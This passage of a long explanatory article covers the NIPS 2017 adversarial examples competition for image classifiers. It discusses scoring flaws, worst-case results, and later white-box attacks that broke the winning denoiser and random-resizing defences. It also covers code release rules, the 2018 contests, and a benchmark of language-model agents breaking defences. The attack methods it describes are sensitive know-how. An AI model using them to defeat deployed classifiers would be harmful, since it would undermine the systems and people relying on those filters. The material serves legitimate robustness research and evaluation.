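|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL, non-targeted attack | 4 | 4 | momentum |
| TSAIL, targeted attack (ε ≥ 8) | 4 | 1 | momentum, steps of different sizes |
| Huang, non-targeted attack | 2 | 5 | random transformations |
| Akiba's team, non-targeted attack | 4 | 4 | a trained attack network |
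| TSAIL, defence | 2 | 2 | a denoiser for each network |
| Xie's team, defence | 1 | 0 | random resizing and padding |
| Berdibekov, defence | 4 | 0 | a median filter |

Because both sides relied on the same adversarially trained networks, the contest depended largely on what each team added to them.

The organisers' colleagues had trained the public networks on examples from single-step attacks, which helps to explain why such additions worked so well. Kurakin's *Adversarially trained ImageNet models* lists five of these networks, one of which dates from December 2017, too late for the contest. Their training left iterative attacks, which most teams used, as the main threat to a defence built on these networks. Iterative perturbations fit their surrogates closely, and processing the image first can spoil that fit.

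Neither adversarial training nor input transformation was enough without the other. Tramèr's adversarially trained network came 56th on its own, the median filter did almost nothing for ordinary networks, and random resizing and padding left ordinary networks open to single-step attacks. The Tsinghua team could use two ordinary networks because its denoiser was trained on adversarial examples, including ones from iterative attacks.

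## Did a high score mean that a defence was robust?

Defences were ranked by their average scores, so one could rank high and still do very badly against a particular attack. The Tsinghua team's defence correctly labelled 95.3% of all the attacked images, but only 11.8% of those from the attack that worked best against it. Kurakin and colleagues published these worst-case scores next to the averages for the leading entries.

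| Rank | Defence | Average score | Score against its hardest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL (Tsinghua) | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim (Xie's team) | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko (Berdibekov) | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Tramèr's network alone (baseline) | 77.3% | 1.9% |

Rafael Moraes's defence had the best worst-case result, but it still mislabelled almost half of the images from one attack. The organisers do not describe how the defence worked.

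### What the average hides

Each of the 145 attacks in the calculation accounts for only 0.69 percentage points of a defence's average. A defence that is perfect against 144 attacks and fails completely against the other still averages 99.3%. The Tsinghua team won by almost three points, so its defence could have failed completely against four attacks that it had resisted perfectly and still come first.

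The published points show that the team's worst result barely lowered its score. Its defence made 33,956 errors in all, and 4,408 of them (13%) came from the single hardest attack. Against the other 144 attacks it averaged 95.9%, only slightly more than its official score. Few other attacks can have been as damaging, because the remaining errors were enough for at most 11 more to fool the defence on at least half of the images.

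Whether the average or the worst case matters more depends on the attacker. The average describes an attacker who picks one of the 145 programs at random. An attacker who can find out which program works best will always use it, which reduces the defence's accuracy to 11.8%. An attacker with a single attempt and no feedback falls between the two, because he would at least pick an attack that had done well in his own tests.

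The worst-case score is still too kind to a defence, because it assumes that the attacker uses the same program for every image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend running many attacks and counting the best one for each image. In the notation of the scoring formulas, this gives

$$P(d) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \min_{a \in A} \big[\, d(a(I_k)) = y_k \,\big] \;\le\; W(d)$$

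Suppose two attacks each fool a defence on 50 of 100 images. Its worst-case score, *W*, is 50%. If the two attacks fool it on different images, an attacker who has both can fool it on all 100, so *P* is zero. The organisers had the labels needed to compute *P* but published only *W*.

The attacks also did badly in their worst cases. Huang's non-targeted attack had the best worst case, fooling its hardest defence on 34.1% of the images. So for every attack, at least one defence labelled at least about two thirds of the attacked images correctly. The Tsinghua team's attack beat Huang's by half a point on average, but fooled its hardest defence on only 13.6% of the images.

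### How the score depended on who entered

A defence's average also depends on how good the attacks in the contest were, and many were weak. The organisers' one-step sample attack came 44th among 91 non-targeted attacks, so about half of the teams in that track did no better than a program they had been given. In the targeted track, the iterative sample came 24th among 65, ahead of more than 60% of the entries. Every weak attack that processed all the images counted as much as the winning attacks did.

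Targeted attacks made up about two fifths of all the attacks submitted, and they raised the defences' averages because they transfer so badly. A defence scored a point whenever it gave the true label, and a perturbation aimed at one particular wrong label often leaves the true one in place on an unfamiliar network. Targeted attacks still lowered the accuracy of unfamiliar networks in FatFingers' tests. Kurakin and colleagues do not give separate scores for the two kinds of attack, so their report does not show how much the targeted ones raised the averages.

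The mix of attacks can even change how the defences rank. In a hypothetical contest with 145 attacks, defence X labels 90% of the images correctly against every attack. Defence Y labels 99% correctly against weak attacks but only 70% against strong ones.

| Strong attacks | Weak attacks | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 125 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| 45 | 100 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 45 | 90.0% | 79.0% |

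Y wins the first contest and loses the last, although neither program has changed. The Tsinghua defence's 95.3% score therefore depended on the attacks it faced in autumn 2017 as well as on the defence itself.

The attacks, too, benefited from weak opponents. About half of the defences scored lower than Tramèr's publicly available network did on its own. This is how the best attack could succeed 78.2% of the time even though the best defence was right 95.3% of the time.

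The time limit may have weakened the attacks further. Athalye and colleagues argue that a test should not limit an attacker's computing power, for example by allowing fewer than several thousand steps, because making a defence slower to attack does not make it more robust. The leading iterative attacks in the competition took between 10 and 40 steps. But this objection is weaker for a transfer contest than for a white-box test, because extra steps can make an attack worse at fooling unknown networks.

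### Giving more weight to strong opponents

Anil Thomas, whose defence came third, tried to correct for weak opponents. His PageRank-style ranking, published on Kaggle, gives an attack more credit for fooling a defence that few other attacks can fool.

Take an invented case with a strong defence that scores 0.9 and a weak one that scores 0.3. Attack P fools the strong defence 10% of the time and the weak one 90%, for a plain average of 50%. Attack Q fools them 30% and 60% of the time, which averages 45%. If each defence counts in proportion to its score, the order changes:

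$$P: \frac{0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.3 \times 0.90}{1.2} = 0.30 \qquad\quad Q: \frac{0.9 \times 0.30 + 0.3 \times 0.60}{1.2} = 0.375$$

A full ranking of this type then uses the new attack scores to reweight the defences, and repeats the calculation until the numbers settle.

The attack by Akiba's team came fourth in the official ranking and first in Thomas's. Yet its worst-case score was 13.5%, the lowest in the non-targeted top five, so at least one defence labelled more than 86% of its images correctly. A weighted average can be high despite a weak result like this, and it covers only the submitted attacks.

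### What happened when attackers knew the defence

No attack in the contest had been designed against a particular rival defence. Xie and colleagues had, however, tested random resizing and padding against attackers who knew about it. In their hardest test, the attacker had the network's weights and knew the range of possible sizes and positions, but not which of the 12,528 patterns the program would draw. The attacker therefore looked for changes to the image that fooled the network under 21 fixed patterns at once.

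On 500 images, the defence with Tramèr's adversarially trained network kept 93.5% and 86.1% accuracy against the two iterative attacks, and its accuracy against the single-step attacks was in the same range. With an ordinary Inception v3 behind the random step, accuracy fell as low as 32.8%. The team wrote that the strongest attack would target all the patterns at once, but called this "computationally impossible" because there were so many.

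Athalye and colleagues showed that an attacker doesn't need to go through all the patterns, only to draw a few new ones at each step and follow the average gradient. Huang had done something similar in the competition to make his attack transfer. Athalye's group thought the changes in Xie's test had fitted the 21 fixed patterns too closely.

Their attacker knew the weights and the method but not the random draws, as in Xie's test. They used 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and a perturbation limit of about 8. The accuracy of Inception v3 with random resizing and padding fell to 0.0%, and the attacker could make it give any chosen label. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, so lucky draws do not explain the result.

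The winning denoiser was easier to break. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked it with an unmodified standard iterative method, using full knowledge of both the denoiser and the classifier and a perturbation limit of 4. Accuracy fell to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded on every image. The denoiser is itself a neural network, so an attacker can treat it and the classifier as one network and compute the gradient through both.

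The Tsinghua team called some of its own tests white-box, although the attacker in them did not know about the denoiser. In a footnote to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, the team concedes that such attacks should be called "oblivious", a term introduced by Carlini and Wagner. Athalye and Carlini reply that security against oblivious attackers is not useful. Carlini and Wagner had defined this attacker as extremely weak to show that some defences failed even against it.

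A third group, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), independently reached the same results. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, they tested the ideas behind the competition's two best defences with a limit of 2, half the smallest value the competition used.

| Defence | Tested by | What the attacker did not know | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding, Inception v3 | Xie and colleagues | the patterns drawn | 10 | 32.8% |
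| Random resizing and padding, Inception v3 | Athalye and colleagues | the patterns drawn | about 8 | 0.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Uesato and colleagues | the patterns drawn | 2 | about 1% |
| Guided denoiser | Athalye and Carlini | nothing | 4 | 0% |
| Guided denoiser | Uesato and colleagues | nothing | 2 | 0% |

These papers broke the ideas behind the two entries, but not necessarily the entries themselves. Uesato's group deliberately tested each idea on its own, and Athalye's group used an ordinary Inception v3, while Xie's entry used Tramèr's network. Athalye and Carlini describe one denoiser in front of one classifier, but the winning entry averaged four such pairs. The later tests therefore have no figure directly comparable to Xie's 86.1% for the combined defence.

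Attacks would probably have broken the full entries too. Athalye and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a combination of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member. Tramèr's network could contribute little against an informed attacker. In Xie's own experiments, Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack cut the network's accuracy to 0.9% without a random step to protect it.

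Some of the tests in those experiments also appear to have been too weak. When Xie and colleagues attacked Tramèr's network directly with the fast gradient sign method, its accuracy was 84.4% at ε = 2, 87.4% at ε = 5 and 90.2% at ε = 10. True robustness cannot improve as the limit grows, because every change permitted at 2 is also permitted at 10, so the single-step attack must have missed changes that would have worked. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a symptom of a masked gradient. Other symptoms are that a one-step attack beats an iterative one, that an attack without access to the model beats one with access, and that random guessing finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none.

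### Why a weak test can only flatter a defence

In ordinary machine learning, the error rate on held-back data may come out slightly too high or too low, but it has no tendency in either direction. Uesato and colleagues explain why this is different for adversarial examples. Let *L* be the share of images for which some permitted change would fool the classifier, and let $\hat{L}(a)$ be the share for which attack *a* finds one. An attack can overlook such a change but cannot find one that doesn't exist, so $\hat{L}(a)$ is never larger than *L*. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

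$$\text{obscurity}(a) = L - \hat{L}(a) \ge 0$$

For the denoiser at ε = 2, an attack computed without the denoiser fooled the classifier on 25% of the images, and an attack computed through the denoiser fooled it on all of them. Accuracy fell from 75% to 0%, so the obscurity to the first attack was 75 percentage points. A test with only the first attack cannot measure this gap, because measuring it requires a better attack. The 95.3% and the 11.8% in the competition's results are therefore both upper limits on how well the winning defence would do against the best possible attack.

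### What the organisers claimed

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that practical applications "may be able to achieve reasonable level of robustness" in the black-box case, where the attacker has no access to the model. But they did not present the winning defences as secure. They pointed out the low worst-case scores and wrote that an adversary who can find the right examples will still fool these models. They also stated that denoising and similar defences fail when the attacker knows about them. The white-box results therefore do not contradict the organisers' claims.

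Researchers disagree about how much the black-box case matters. The Tsinghua team considers it more important than the white-box case because attackers rarely have a copy of a deployed system. Uesato's group broke the team's denoiser but still considers it real progress against attackers without access, and gives the competition much of the credit. Athalye and Carlini, however, argue that even an attacker without access may know what type of defence a system uses, and that in their experience defences that fail white-box tests tend to fail black-box tests too.

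Athalye and Carlini have the better argument for any defence that people will use for long. The contest measured how the denoiser performed while its design was secret. Once the team published the design, an attacker could add a denoiser to his surrogate models. The 95.3% score was accurate for the attackers of 2017, who could not do this.

Two of the organisers, Kurakin and Goodfellow, later wrote guidelines for such tests, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), with Carlini, Athalye and others. They observe that other researchers quickly refute most proposed defences.

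### How researchers test defences now

Tests today usually give the attacker full access to the model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, runs AutoAttack on each entry. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks, some using the model's gradients and others only querying it, with no settings for the tester to choose. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark. The paper also reports accuracy against the most effective of several attacks on each image, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended.

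The maintainers of RobustBench accept only certain types of model, because a fixed set of attacks can overestimate the robustness of defences that only make the gradient useless. They also invite other researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and want to show the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each model. They do not require an adaptive attack for every entry, because designing one takes a lot of time and nobody can standardise the process.

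For ImageNet, the leaderboard uses a perturbation limit of 4. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 30 classifiers there, with an average accuracy of 46.7% under attack. The best one labels 62.1% of the attacked photographs correctly and 78.8% of the unaltered ones, so it keeps about 79% of its correct answers. These figures are lower than the 95.3% of 2017, but the competition's photographs were much easier and its attackers knew much less about the defences. The denoiser scored 0% in Athalye and Carlini's test, which is a fairer comparison because it also used ImageNet photographs, full access and a limit of 4.

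Bunzel compared each of the 30 robust classifiers with an ordinarily trained one of the same design and found that the robust ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered photographs. The denoiser had lowered Inception v3's accuracy by only 0.6 points. The defences that won in 2017 were attractive because they hardly affected normal accuracy, but they left the underlying classifier about as easy to fool as before.

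The choice of attack still affects the result. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports the accuracy of classifiers from the leaderboard on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, under AutoAttack and under a single iterative attack with 100 steps. Eleven of them scored between 38.8% and 53.6% under AutoAttack, which was 2.3 to 6 percentage points lower than under the single attack. One classifier was 2.4 points ahead of another under the single attack but slightly behind it under AutoAttack.

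Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, criticise AutoAttack because a good result may only mean that the attacks were weak, which is much the same concern that led Google Brain to hold a contest. They also object to testing at a single perturbation limit. When they varied the limit, all ten ImageNet classifiers they compared moved by at least two places in the ranking. They propose running a large pool of attacks and recording the smallest change to each image with which any attack succeeds. Each defence then gets a curve showing the share of images that withstand the attacks at each limit. The competition also used several limits, but its score combined the results into one number.

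Adaptive attacks remain the hardest part to organise because they need an expert for each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this work. Its agent broke 75% of the defences that resembled homework exercises, but only 13% of those from real research code, or 21% with a stronger language model. Language models have become much better at programming since the paper came out in March 2025, so these rates are probably out of date. If such agents become reliable, contest organisers could attack every entry with a program written against it, which would have been impractical by hand for the 107 defences of 2017.

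## What code had to be published, and what did later competitions build on it?

Several leading teams published their 2017 code, but there is no good evidence that the rules required it. Kurakin and colleagues describe the tasks, time limit, scoring and schedule in detail without mentioning a requirement to publish code. No such requirement appears on the NIPS page about the five contests either, although NIPS uses the same page to promise an open-source dataset from the chatbot contest.

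Entrants also had to accept the rules on Kaggle's website. The organisers' report and the entrants' own accounts don't quote any wording from those rules about publishing code, so it is unclear whether the rules required it. If they did, it is also unclear whether the requirement applied to all entrants or only the winners, and which licence it specified.

Publishing code seems slightly more likely to have been optional than required. The organisers' report describes the entries of six teams but links to code from only three: Xie's team, Akiba's team and Huang. If the best teams had been required to publish, the organisers would probably have linked to all of their code. Akiba mentions that his team put its code on GitHub, but not that anyone required this. The evidence is weak, because a team without a link may still have published its code, as the Tsinghua team did.

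The licence on the organisers' sample programs did not require anyone to publish their code either. In *kaggle-nips-2017-adversarial-attack*, toshi-k says that all of the entries published there were based on these samples, and that the samples have an MIT licence. That licence lets anyone change the code and keep the changes private. People who pass on copies only have to include the original copyright notice.

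Participants had their own reasons to publish code. The Tsinghua team wanted its attack to serve as a benchmark. The participant who shared basic PyTorch programs during the contest wrote in *PyTorch starters for NIPS 2017 Adversarial Attacks and Defense* that "the more people involved, the more interesting it'll get".

### What the organisers and teams published

The organisers distributed a development kit through CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks. *targeted adversarial training*, a GitHub project that reproduces the kit's instructions, lists three non-targeted sample attacks: one uses the fast gradient sign method, one adds random noise, and one copies the image unchanged. The only targeted sample attack takes a single step, and the organisers call it "not particularly good". The only sample defence is an ordinary Inception v3. The organisers seem to have added stronger samples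 later, because toshi-k started from an iterative targeted attack and a defence that used Tramèr's network.

The kit's scoring script can save the label each defence gave to each altered image. Anyone with a set of published attacks and defences can use these labels to compute the stricter image-by-image score that Athalye and colleagues recommended.

The Tsinghua team published its three winning entries separately. The *Guided-Denoise* repository, from the GitHub user lfz, contains the code for training the denoiser with either the guided loss or the plain pixel loss. It also includes the attacks that produced the training images. The trained weights must be downloaded separately. The instructions cover generating training images and training a denoiser, but not running the finished entry.

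*Non Targeted Adversarial Attacks* contains the winning non-targeted attack. It links to the eight surrogate networks and to 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs on a university server. The team also added its method to CleverHans, so people can use the attack without the original program.

Huang published programs for all three tracks, with comments marking some known bugs. His code is also the only place to find the exact distribution of his random transformations, which include rotating and stretching images. In the organisers' report, he says only that the transformations are small and refers readers to the code for details.

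Less successful entrants also published code. Two entrants who presented their work in Vancouver published *pytorch nips2017 adversarial*, which contains experiments and competition programs. They describe the code as "far from production quality" and write that they abandoned many parts of it. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the entrant mahnerak put programs for all three tracks on GitHub under the MIT licence on 6 October 2017, five days after the deadline.

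### What is missing or fragile

Most of these programs need large files of network weights stored elsewhere. The repository by mahnerak is less than nine kilobytes, so it cannot contain any. The two PyTorch entrants had converted Google's adversarially trained networks to PyTorch, which would have been useful to many researchers, but they had nowhere to host the files and offered them only on request.

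The attack by Akiba's team depends most heavily on a single file, the trained attack network, which iwiwi stores on Dropbox. The container for running it is under a separate account. Without the Dropbox file, the remaining code would be of little use, because the network itself carries out the attack. The repository explains how to run the network but not how to train it, and the team used 128 graphics processors for training. An iterative attack is easier to restore because it needs only ordinary classifiers, which are available from several places.

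The code also depends on old software. The kit's example container uses TensorFlow 1.1. Huang's attack distorts images with a function from TensorFlow's contrib module, which Google removed in version 2 in 2019, so the program fails on a current installation unless someone rewrites that step. The Docker containers include the old library, but they help only while someone hosts them.

The published code may also differ from what the organisers ran. The PyTorch entrants keep their final-round programs in a repository on another website, so a reader who finds only the GitHub version might test the wrong code.

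### Compulsory release in 2018

The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge did require participants to release their code as open source "to be eligible for the final scoring", according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*. AIcrowd's *challenge rules* contains the same condition for an attack track. Wieland Brendel of the University of Tübingen led the contest, and Kurakin was one of his co-organisers.

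The rule therefore applied to every team that wanted a final ranking, not just to the winners. A team could still compete in the earlier rounds while keeping its code private, and apparently even win a prize. AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Targeted Attack Track)* lists a prize of 250 dollars in cloud computing credits for each of the top 20 teams in every track, based on the standings on 28 September, about five weeks before the final deadline.

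In their proposal for the contest, Brendel and colleagues let participants choose any open-source licence recognised by the Open Source Initiative. They wanted others to be able to reproduce the results. Teams uploaded their work to code repositories on the contest's own server, and the submission system built a Docker container from each repository. At the end, the organisers only had to make the repositories public. The published code would then match the code they had evaluated, which nobody could be sure of in the 2017 competition.

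The rule covers "the code of their submissions" and does not mention training code. A defence's weights presumably had to be available to the system too, since it built each container from the repository. But a team could apparently comply without showing how it had trained its network, so others could test the defence but not necessarily recreate it.

### How the 2018 contest measured robustness

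The 2018 contest had the same three tracks but measured success differently. In 2017 an attack could change each colour value by at most ε, and the organisers counted how often it succeeded. In 2018 there was no such limit, but an attack had to fool the defence with as small a change as possible, and the organisers measured the size of that change.

They used the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 colour values. Changing every value by 1 gives a distance of about 111, and so does changing only the 300 values in a ten-by-ten patch by 6.4 each. An attack could therefore concentrate its changes in one part of the picture, which the 2017 limit would have restricted.

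To write the scores in symbols, let $a(I_k, d)$ be the image that attack *a* makes from photograph $I_k$ to fool defence *d*. $A_5$ and $D_5$ are the five best attacks and the five best defences. The scores are

$$R(d) = \operatorname*{median}_{k}\; \min_{a \in A_5} \big\| a(I_k, d) - I_k \big\|_2$$

$$R(a) = \operatorname*{median}_{k,\; d \in D_5} \big\| a(I_k, d) - I_k \big\|_2$$

A high score is good for a defence and bad for an attack. This invented example tests one defence against three attacks on three photographs, and the numbers are distances.

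| Photograph | Attack P | Attack Q | Attack R | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| Median | 7 | 6 | 9 | 4 |

Attack Q ranks highest, with a median of 6. The defence scores only 4, because its score uses the best attack on each photograph. This corrects two weaknesses of the 2017 average. Weak attacks can no longer raise a defence's score, and the score now fully counts the advantage an attacker gains by switching programs between photographs.

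The median also has a weakness, because a defence could be trivially easy to fool on almost half of the images without lowering its score. If the defence in the example mislabelled photograph 2 before anyone altered it, the smallest change for that photograph would be 0, but the median would still be 4. Brendel and colleagues chose the median so that a few extreme values would not distort the score, but those values may be the most interesting ones in a security test.

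In 2017 an attacker gained nothing by making a defence crash, but in 2018 an attack counted as successful if the defence returned no label for a valid image. When an attack failed, the organisers replaced its result with a plain grey picture, which normally meant a very large distance.

### More feedback, new images and no random answers

An attack had 900 seconds for ten images, or 90 seconds per image, compared with five seconds in 2017. A defence had to answer each query within 40 milliseconds, so the 1,000 queries allowed per image took at most 40 seconds and left the attack at least 50 seconds for its own calculations.

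Teams could also get feedback much more often than in 2017, when they received it only three times. From 18 July to 1 November, they could submit up to five programs per track every day, and the system tested each one on 200 images against the current top five opponents. The organisers determined a new top five in two larger rounds.

The organisers again collected their own test photographs, which Kurakin was to provide, according to the proposal. They chose the format of Tiny ImageNet, a public collection of 100,000 pictures of 64 by 64 pixels with 200 labels. They rejected full-size ImageNet pictures because training and testing on them took too much computing power for many potential entrants, and CIFAR-10 because its tiny pictures are often hard even for people to recognise.

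They released 500 of their own photographs for development and kept the test images secret. They originally planned to have 4,500 test images, but their final account is inconsistent about how many there were. It gives a total of 600, but also describes two development rounds with 200 different secret images each and a final round with 500 more, which makes 900.

The rules required each defence to give the same label whenever it received the same image. This would have excluded the defence that came second in 2017, because Xie's team resized and padded every image at random. Brendel and colleagues do not explain the rule, but if answers were random, an altered image might fool a defence on one query and fail on the next, so they could not measure a definite smallest change that fools it. Random noise also disrupts attacks that rely on comparing answers.

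Defences could still use randomness if it stayed fixed. One of the organisers' sample defences used "frozen" noise, which does not change from one query to the next. Xie's team could have qualified in the same way, by drawing its 30 patterns of resizing and padding once and keeping them. But an attacker could then have used queries to find a change that worked against those particular patterns.

Defences also had to classify each image separately and keep no information about earlier ones. Otherwise a defence could have stored the original photograph when an attack first sent it, then recognised the altered versions that followed. Toshi-k's 2017 defence used statistics from the whole batch, so this rule would have excluded it too.

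### What won in 2018

The winning defence, by the team Petuum-CMU, used a new form of adversarial training called TRADES. With *J* for the loss and $f(x)$ for the network's output, the training minimises the average of

$$J\big(f(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} J\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

The left term is small when the network labels the original photograph correctly. The right term is small when no permitted change to the photograph alters the network's output much, whether or not that output is correct. A smaller λ gives more weight to robustness. The team trained three networks this way and combined their logits, giving the largest network half the weight.

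Petuum-CMU also won the targeted attack track and came third in the untargeted one. As surrogates, it used networks that it had trained by the same method. Rony and Hafemann won the untargeted track and came third in both of the others. They found that changes computed on adversarially trained networks transferred better. In their example, following the gradient of such a network led to a much smaller successful change than following the gradient of an ordinary one. A team that could train robust networks therefore had an advantage in both attack and defence.

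As a crude fallback, their targeted attack returned an unrelated training photograph of the target object when it failed to produce the target label. This counted as a success with a very large change, but using the median limited how much it lowered the score.

The best attacks of 2018 could make only 1,000 queries per image, but they came much closer to the strength of white-box attacks than the organisers' sample attacks had. Brendel and colleagues conclude that a deployed system is not safe just because its owner hides the model or limits the number of queries.

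### What the 2018 contest took from 2017

Some of the influence of 2017 is documented, but hardly any of it came from the code of the competing teams.

| Used in 2018 | Source | What people reused |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the development kit | the 2017 kit, Brendel's earlier benchmark and older contests | the organisers' code and tutorials |
| Ensemble adversarial training | Tramèr's group | a published method |
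| Smooth noise in Brunner and Diehl's attack | accounts of the best 2017 defences | a published description |
| Brunner and Diehl's surrogates | the 2018 organisers | supplied networks |
| Petuum-CMU's gradient attacks | Foolbox, a library by two of the 2018 organisers | code from outside the 2017 contest |

Brendel and colleagues do not specify which parts of the 2017 kit they adapted. None of the winning teams mentions using a program submitted in 2017 or the momentum method behind the Tsinghua attacks. One reason is probably that the public networks of 2017 took pictures of 299 by 299 pixels and chose among 1,000 labels, so teams had to train new networks for the later competition's smaller pictures and 200 labels.

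The team that came second in the defence track extended ensemble adversarial training. Like Tramèr's group, it generated training examples on three other networks, but it used attacks of many steps instead of one or two. It stopped each attack as soon as the image fooled a partly trained defence, so some examples were stronger than others. Without this early stopping, the extra examples did not improve the defence.

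Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, who came second in the targeted track, credit the 2017 results for part of their attack. They started from the Boundary Attack, which takes an image that already has the wrong label and changes it at random. It keeps a change if the image is still mislabelled, and gradually moves closer to the original photograph. Most random changes fail, so the attack normally needs a great many queries.

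Brunner and Diehl observed that the winning defences of 2017 had used denoisers and random transformations. They reasoned that both act as low-pass filters, which weaken fine detail and preserve gradual changes. For example, if an attack changes four neighbouring colour values by +8, −8, +8 and −8, a filter that averages each value with the next reduces the changes to 0, 0 and 0, which removes the attack. The same filter turns changes of +8, +8, −8 and −8 into +8, 0 and −8, so much of the attack survives. Brunner and Diehl therefore drew their changes from Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern that computer artists use for things like clouds, and the attack needed far fewer queries.

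Their reasoning does not fully explain this success, because the winning denoiser of 2017 was more than a smoothing filter and none of the winning defences of 2018 used a denoiser. Smooth noise may have helped mainly by giving the attack fewer possibilities to search.

Another entry supports this explanation. Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong, a member of the 2017 Tsinghua team, came second in the untargeted track. Their attack drew random noise on a grid of ten by ten pixels, enlarged it smoothly to 40 by 40, and placed it in the middle of the picture, so it searched over 300 numbers instead of the picture's 12,288. They took their starting images from an attack on one of the organisers' sample networks, so they too benefited from a supplied network but not from a 2017 program.

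### Two other contests of 2018

The 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) stayed closer to the 2017 format. Cihang Xie, who had come second in 2017 with random resizing and padding, was on the team that won the defence track. The team's network had denoising steps between its layers instead of a single one before the classifier. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, 2019) reports that the network labelled 50.6% of the images correctly against 48 unknown attacks, about ten percentage points more than the runner-up.

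That figure is well below the 95.3% of 2017, but the scoring was much stricter. A defence received credit for an image only if it labelled every attacker's version correctly. Xie's team also tested its method against the five strongest attacks of 2017, so those attacks were reused as complete programs. It is unclear whether CAAD required entrants to publish their code.

Google's researchers instead set up a contest with no limit on changes to the image. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that researchers had used small changes so that they could assume the correct label stayed the same. A real attacker has no reason to respect that limit and can submit any picture. The goal was a classifier that never makes a confident mistake, so, unlike in 2017, a system could be unsure about a strange picture without failing.

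### Should a contest require teams to publish?

Compulsory release makes it easier for others to check the results. Because the Tsinghua team had released its code, Athalye and Carlini, in *Guided-Denoise*, could publish their white-box attack on the winning denoiser's method as a modified copy of the team's repository, so anyone can rerun the attack.

Because releasing code was voluntary in 2017, the public record of some top defences is incomplete. Rafael Moraes's defence had the best worst-case score that year, which makes it one of the most interesting entries for studying robustness, but the organisers' report neither describes it nor links to its code. The report also doesn't describe the defences in third and fifth place. Under the 2018 rule, all of these teams would have had to publish their code or give up their final ranking.

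The available numbers do not clearly support the common objection that such a rule deters entrants, especially companies that want to protect their work. The table compares the number of people in the 2017 teams, taken from the 2018 proposal, with the number of participants in 2018.

| Track | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | 187 | 352 |
| Non-targeted attack | 153 | 96 |
| Targeted attack | 107 | 63 |

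Between 2017 and 2018, participation fell by about 40% in the attack tracks but nearly doubled in the defence track. All three tracks had the same publication rule, so the rule alone cannot explain the difference. Writing an attack that uses queries was probably harder than adapting one of the 2017 samples. The counts are also not fully comparable, because the 2018 figures may include people who took part only in the early rounds and never had to publish anything. Several 2017 entrants worked for companies, including Sony Mobile and Microsoft, and at least Akiba's employer, Preferred Networks, let its team publish the code.

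Another drawback is that published attacks are ready for misuse. The notes on the Tsinghua attack include instructions for replacing its surrogates with other networks. The added danger seems small here, because the method fits into two lines of mathematics and the team had already described it in a paper. A trained network like the one from Akiba's team saves an attacker more work. The 2018 attacks may be more dangerous, since they can adapt to a system that only returns labels. But the owner of an image filter needs the same programs to test whether the filter can withstand them.

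Shared code can also make the entries too similar. In 2017 Tramèr's network gave everyone a better starting point, but so many teams relied on it that the contest produced little evidence about other kinds of defence. The 2018 organisers partly avoided this problem by publishing the teams' code only at the end. This prevented teams from copying rivals during the contest while still allowing the next contest to start from the best entries.

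A publication rule would be more useful if it also covered trained weights and training code, and if the organisers kept their own copies of everything. In 2017 they already had complete, working versions of all 263 final entries because they had to run them. Publishing those, with the teams' permission, would have avoided the missing Moraes defence and the dependence on a Dropbox link.

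## How have the images and the winning entries been used in research since?

The DEV set has become a standard test set for transfer attacks. Researchers usually call it the "ImageNet-compatible" dataset or the NIPS 2017 dataset. It is small, and each image has a true label and a target label. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (Dong, Pang and colleagues, 2019) used it for experiments. *IDATA* (2026), which describes an attack built on an image generator, still calls it "a standard benchmark for transferability evaluation".

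The top three defences became standard targets. Papers refer to them as HGD (the guided denoiser), R&P (random resizing and padding) and NIPS-r3 (the third-placed entry, by Anil Thomas). Thomas put his defence on GitHub. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) says it applies a series of transformations to the image, including JPEG compression, rotation, shifting and zooming.

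### Three extensions of the momentum attack

Other researchers soon treated the Tsinghua team's momentum attack as the one to beat. Three extensions in particular became standard methods themselves.

Cihang Xie developed input diversity by adapting his own defence for use in an attack. At each step, with a set probability, the program randomly resizes and pads the image before computing the gradient, so the perturbation has to work at many sizes and positions.

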